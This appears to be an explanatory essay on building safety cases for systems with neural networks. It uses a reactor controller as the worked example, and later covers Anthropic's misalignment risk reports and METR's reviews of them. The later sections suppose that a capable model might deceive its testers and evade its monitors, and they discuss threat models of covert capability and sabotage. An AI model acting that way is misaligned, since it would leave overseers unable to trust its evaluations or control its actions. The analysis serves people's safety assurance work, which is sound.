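| Timing: each output arrives within 0.1 seconds | 3 milliseconds per decision in tests | The tested processor and software |
| Version: the running network is the tested one | Digital fingerprint of the tested file | Until the next update |

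Each premise also needs someone who is responsible for it, a way to notice a violation and a planned response:

| Premise | Owner | Runtime monitor | Response to a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Plant operator | Run the optimizer before each start | Do not start |
| Network error | Machine learning team | Rerun the optimizer on one step in eight, and on the rest after the run | Shut down and withdraw the network |
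| Model | Process engineers | Compare each measured state with the prediction | Shut down |
| Sensors | Instrument engineers | Compare two independent sensors | Shut down |
| Timing | Software team | Timer in the valve controller | Shut down |
| Version | Release manager | Compare fingerprints at start-up | Do not start |

The most important item in the entry is the missing evidence for the model, because Hertneck and colleagues tested their network only in simulation. An operator would have to reserve part of the error tolerance for the model's errors, as Nubert and colleagues did for their robot arm, and then test the network against the smaller tolerance that remains. Until then, the claim applies only to the simulated reactor.

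The monitors differ in what they can prevent. A failed start-up check stops the run before anything happens. The monitor for the network's error reports a violation about seven steps late, so it mainly protects future runs.

The last part of the entry records the doubts that people have considered. Bloomfield and Rushby make this a central part of their method for writing such arguments, Assurance 2.0. It asks authors to search actively for defeaters, and either to answer each one or to accept the remaining risk openly. The reactor's entry might include these:

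- The team may have tested several networks and kept the one that passed. Answer: it tested the chosen network again on new runs, whose number it had fixed in advance.
- The 45 violations may come from one part of the operating range. Answer: the team mapped their starting states, excluded the worst region and repeated the test without it.
- Operators may change the target during a run. Answer: the software doesn't allow it.
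- The optimizer may contain a bug, and the network's training data and its monitor both rely on it. Answer: a separate short program checks that each plan meets the constraints.
- The real reactor may differ from the model. Unanswered: the plant trials have not taken place.

### Adding up the premises

Suppose the trials have taken place, and the engineers can justify limits for the other premises. The total might then be:

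| Source of harm | Limit per run |
|---|---|
| Network error too large | 0.18% |
| Reactor departs from the model | 0.10% |
| Sensor error too large | 0.05% |
| Output too late | 0.01% |
| Harm when all premises hold, such as a burst pipe | 0.01% |
| Total | 0.35% |

The start and version premises add nothing to the total as long as their checks work, because the reactor doesn't start unless both hold. The total is below the claimed 1 in 200, or 0.5%. The network accounts for about half of the total, so better evidence about the network would help most. With the limit of 1.5% from Hoeffding's inequality, the total would be 1.67% and the claim would fail.

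This addition treats two kinds of doubt alike. The network's error may be too large in one run and not in the next, but a wrong equation in the model affects every run. Suppose a plant makes 1,000 runs a month. A violation rate of 0.18% means about two violations a month. If the engineers put the chance of a wrong equation at 2%, there is a 2% chance that all 1,000 runs lack protection and a 98% chance that none is affected. Adding this 2% to the total gives a correct upper limit on the risk for the next run but a misleading picture of the month. A safety case should therefore list doubts about the model's equations separately.

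### Confidence and failure rates

Readers often confuse the two numbers in the claim "at most 0.18% of runs, with 99% confidence". The 0.18% is an upper limit on the share of the system's runs, and the 99% is the strength of the evidence for that limit. If many teams used this method, at most 1% of them would get a limit that is too low. More testing can raise the confidence without making the reactor safer.

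Reporting only the failure rate hides how often the method could be wrong. One cautious way to combine the numbers is to treat the confidence as a degree of belief and assume that every run fails if the limit is wrong. For 10,000 clean runs, this gives:

| Confidence | Limit on the failure rate | Remaining doubt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.046% | 1% | 1.05% |
| 99.9% | 0.069% | 0.1% | 0.17% |
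| 99.99% | 0.092% | 0.01% | 0.10% |
| 99.999% | 0.115% | 0.001% | 0.12% |

The assumption is far too pessimistic, since a network that fails in every run would not pass 10,000 tests. But the table shows that 99% confidence is too low for a claimed failure rate of 0.046%, because it leaves a 1% chance that the claim is wrong. At 99.99% confidence, the same tests support a claim in which the failure rate and the chance of being wrong are much closer in size.

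### Combining tests with proofs

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines evidence from tests, proofs and assumptions while keeping probability and confidence separate. Each component has a contract, and the evidence for it gives a lower limit p on the probability that the contract holds and a confidence c in that limit. A proof checked by Lean gives p = 1. Tests give an exact limit of the kind used above. A user can also assume a contract with a stated p and c, for instance because a manufacturer guarantees a sensor.

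When two contracts together imply a third, the tool calculates

p = p1 + p2 − 1 and c = c1 × c2.

The first formula is the union bound, written for success instead of failure. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least 0.99 and 0.96, then both hold with probability at least 0.95. The second formula assumes the pieces of evidence are statistically independent. This assumption matters little at high confidence. For two claims at 99.9%, multiplying gives about 99.8%, and so does subtracting both 0.1% doubts from 100%, which doesn't require independence.

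The main example is automatic emergency braking. A radar, a laser and a camera with a neural network each estimate the distance to the car in front, and the software uses the median of the three. The radar is guaranteed to be accurate if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser is guaranteed to be accurate if there is no rain or snow. The network has no guarantee. When both guarantees apply, the median is accurate whatever the network computes, so the accuracy of the distance estimate is unconditional in the network. For example, if the radar reports 19.8 m, the laser 20.3 m and the network 500 m, the median is 20.3 m.

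In the example, the sensor guarantees cover 35% of the scenes. The tool proves the perception contract for those scenes and tests only the other 65%. It then combines both results with a Lean proof about the braking software and an assumption that the brakes work as specified with a probability of at least 99%. After eight hours of testing, it showed with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%. Testing without the sensor guarantees gave a lower bound of 91.55% for the same time and confidence, which the combined method passed within 15 minutes.

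In a second example, a drone must fly along a wall in wind. Proofs and assumptions cover 53% of the scenes, leaving 47% to test, so the same testing budget covers about 1/0.47 ≈ 2.1 times as many scenes as testing the whole drone would. At 99.9% confidence, the upper bound on the failure rate fell by about the same factor, from 0.39% to 0.19%.

Part of the gain comes from trusting the manufacturers. If the radar is less accurate than its specification, the tool's result is wrong for untested scenes. The test results also apply only to the simulator, and the method covers only runs of limited length. These examples are simplified, and 94.59% would be far too low for a real car. They are useful because a reader can trace the final figure back to each assumption, proof and test.

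A person took a long time to write the proofs for the braking system, while Claude Code wrote those for the drone, a system of similar complexity, in a few minutes. Lean checks the proofs either way, so the safety case doesn't depend on who wrote them.

### Updating a premise from field data

Records from the system's use can show whether a limit from earlier tests still holds. Suppose the reactor's team recomputes the optimizer's output for every step of the first 1,000 real runs. If the true violation rate were 0.18%, the chance of finding seven or more violations would be about 0.3%. The entry can set seven violations as the point at which the owner withdraws the claim. The team should choose this number before it sees the data.

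A total count can hide a serious problem in one kind of situation. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, address this by keeping separate counts for each combination of conditions, such as weather and time of day. The data can come from shadow mode, in which a network runs on real inputs but has no influence on the system. With s successes in n trials, and no earlier evidence, their estimates are

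success rate = (s + 1)/(n + 2) and uncertainty = 2/(n + 2).

Without data, the estimated rate is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1. Both formulas then move towards what the data show.

They applied the method to a network that detects people in images from moving cars. The images came from a labelled test set, not from a deployed system:

| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
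|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The overall rate of 0.653 seems very well supported, but the network probably misses about three quarters of people in fog at dawn or dusk. The estimate for fog is rough, since the same statistical model gives a 95% range of about 0.10 to 0.44 for the detection rate. The range may be wider, because several people can appear in one image and the network may miss them for the same reason. An engineer could collect more images of fog or prohibit the system from operating in it.

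Separate estimates also make it easier to recalculate the expected detection rate when operating conditions change. If a new city has clear days 90% of the time and fog at dawn or dusk the other 10%, the expected rate there is 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.61. This requires no new tests, as long as fog in the new city is like fog in the data.

The program may be unable to determine which situation it is in. If it assigns a probability of 80% to clear weather and 20% to rain, a missed person adds 0.8 failures to the count for clear weather and 0.2 to the count for rain. Assigning people to the wrong situation distorts the estimates most where data are scarce. If 20 people from clear days, 13 of them detected, were wrongly counted under fog, the estimated detection rate for fog would rise from 0.25 to 0.43.

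These estimates are averages, and a safety claim usually needs an upper limit. After 10,000 runs without a failure, the formula estimates a failure rate of 0.01%, while the upper limit at 99% confidence is 0.046%. The method also covers only one component at a time. Herd and colleagues leave combining several components to future work, so an engineer would still need something like the union bound to make a claim about the whole system.

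### What to recheck after retraining

If a team retrains the network and changes nothing else, it only has to establish ψ again for the new network and record its fingerprint. The other premises keep their evidence as long as the interface and the operating conditions are the same. For the reactor, other changes require more:

| Change | What to recheck |
|---|---|
| New weights only | Network error, version |
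| Larger network | Network error, version, timing |
| New processor or software library | Network error, timing |
| Wider range of starting states | Start, network error, model |
| New sensor | Sensors, and network error if the noise is different |
| New cooling equipment | Model, then the controller's margins, the theorem's conditions and every premise |

"Operating conditions unchanged" is itself a premise, because a new network can steer the system into different states. Suppose the plant trials compared the reactor with its model while the old network was in control. If the new network lets the temperature rise further on the way to the target, the reactor may reach temperatures those trials never covered. The team can compare the states in the new test runs with those in the trials, and repeat the trials where the states differ.

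Software can help check that the evidence in a safety case came from the network being released. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes a standard record for each safety claim. The record contains the property, the measurement method, the result, the conditions and a fingerprint of the tested model. A program can then block a release if any claim has no record with the current model's fingerprint.

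The rules for combining such records need care. For example, Zhao assigns a robustness score of 0.6 to a pair of voting models whose separate scores are 0.8 and 0.6, and calls taking the minimum conservative. If the scores are shares of inputs that each model handles correctly, the first fails on 20% and the second on 40%. These failures may occur on different inputs, so both models are guaranteed to be right on only 40% of inputs. A team that needs both to be right should therefore use 0.4, the value given by the union bound.

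### A premise that expires

Developers of frontier AI models now publish similar arguments, but without a theorem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do harm without anyone noticing. Others are that severe misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely, and that safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from the known kinds. The report also lists ways these claims could fail. For instance, the models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, or relevant capabilities might change suddenly in larger models.

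METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that the public version left out. Their review was brief and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

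The argument differs in form from the reactor's, which needs all its premises to hold, so their chances of failure add up. A catastrophe of this kind probably requires several things to go wrong together: a model has harmful tendencies, it can act on them unnoticed, and the safeguards fail. Suppose, for illustration, that the evidence limits these chances to 10%, 1% and 20%. The chance of all three happening is then at most 1%, the smallest of the three limits. Multiplying the limits gives 0.02%, but that is valid only if the three are independent, which is doubtful because a very capable model might both deceive its testers and evade its monitors.

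Now suppose that a more capable new model raises the second limit from 1% to 50%. The chance of all three is then at most 10%, and this figure rests on the evidence about the model's tendencies, which Jurkovic and colleagues found inadequate. The old conclusion loses its support even if the safeguards and the training are no worse than before.

The published ratings have moved in this direction. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from misaligned autonomous actions was very low but not fully negligible. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic still rated the risk from misalignment very low in February 2026 but raised the rating to low in August. METR assessed a separate danger, the automation of research, in its *Review of the "Risks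 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In November, it agreed that the risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A premise about limited capabilities therefore needs an expiry condition. Its scope should name the models and the tools they can use, because a better tool can make the same model more capable. The premise's owner should repeat the capability tests before anyone uses a new model, including inside the company. The response should be ready before the premise stops holding, since stronger safeguards may take longer to build than the next model takes to train. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an early version of such a scope, in which Anthropic extended its conclusion to future models only within stated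 limits.

### Clarity or false rigour

Some researchers doubt that safety cases improve such arguments. Feakins and colleagues discuss an objection by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that the approach leads to worse reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A team that must defend the conclusion "safe" may look for support and overlook problems. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer may need only one compelling safety case and can then stop testing.

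Safety engineers call a safety case "paper safety" when it approves what people have already decided. Charles Haddon-Cave used the term in *The Nimrod Review* (2009), his inquiry into a 2006 fire that destroyed a British military aircraft and killed all 14 people on board. He found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed serious hazards, partly because many of those involved assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe anyway. A reviewer should look for circular premises like this one.

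Feakins and colleagues reply that the objections apply to safety cases done badly. In established industries, a safety case begins with the design, identifies hazards and stays in use until the system is retired. They criticise much of the work on frontier AI for starting at the end, with a developer arguing that a finished model is safe because tests found no problem. Aircraft engines, by comparison, are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and tests are only one part of the argument for their safety. They add that if developers use the name but none of these methods, the success of safety cases elsewhere gives no reason to expect success in frontier AI.

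The reactor's argument can meet this standard because its engineers choose the error tolerance and the margins before they train the network. A frontier model has no comparable specification. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of verifying and auditing such models is premature, because companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may show only that training taught the model to do well on them.

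In the reviews, numbered claims made it easier to see that the conclusion depended mainly on limited capabilities. But terms such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely" can't be added or multiplied, so readers can't check whether the claims together justify the overall rating. METR concluded in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion.

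Even a simple premise can fail for a long time if nobody monitors it. Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, these filters were off for 133 million chats with contractors. Any safety argument that assumed they were running everywhere had a false premise for eleven months. An automated daily test could have revealed the gap on the first day by sending a harmless request that the filter should block through each route, and raising an alarm if it wasn't blocked.
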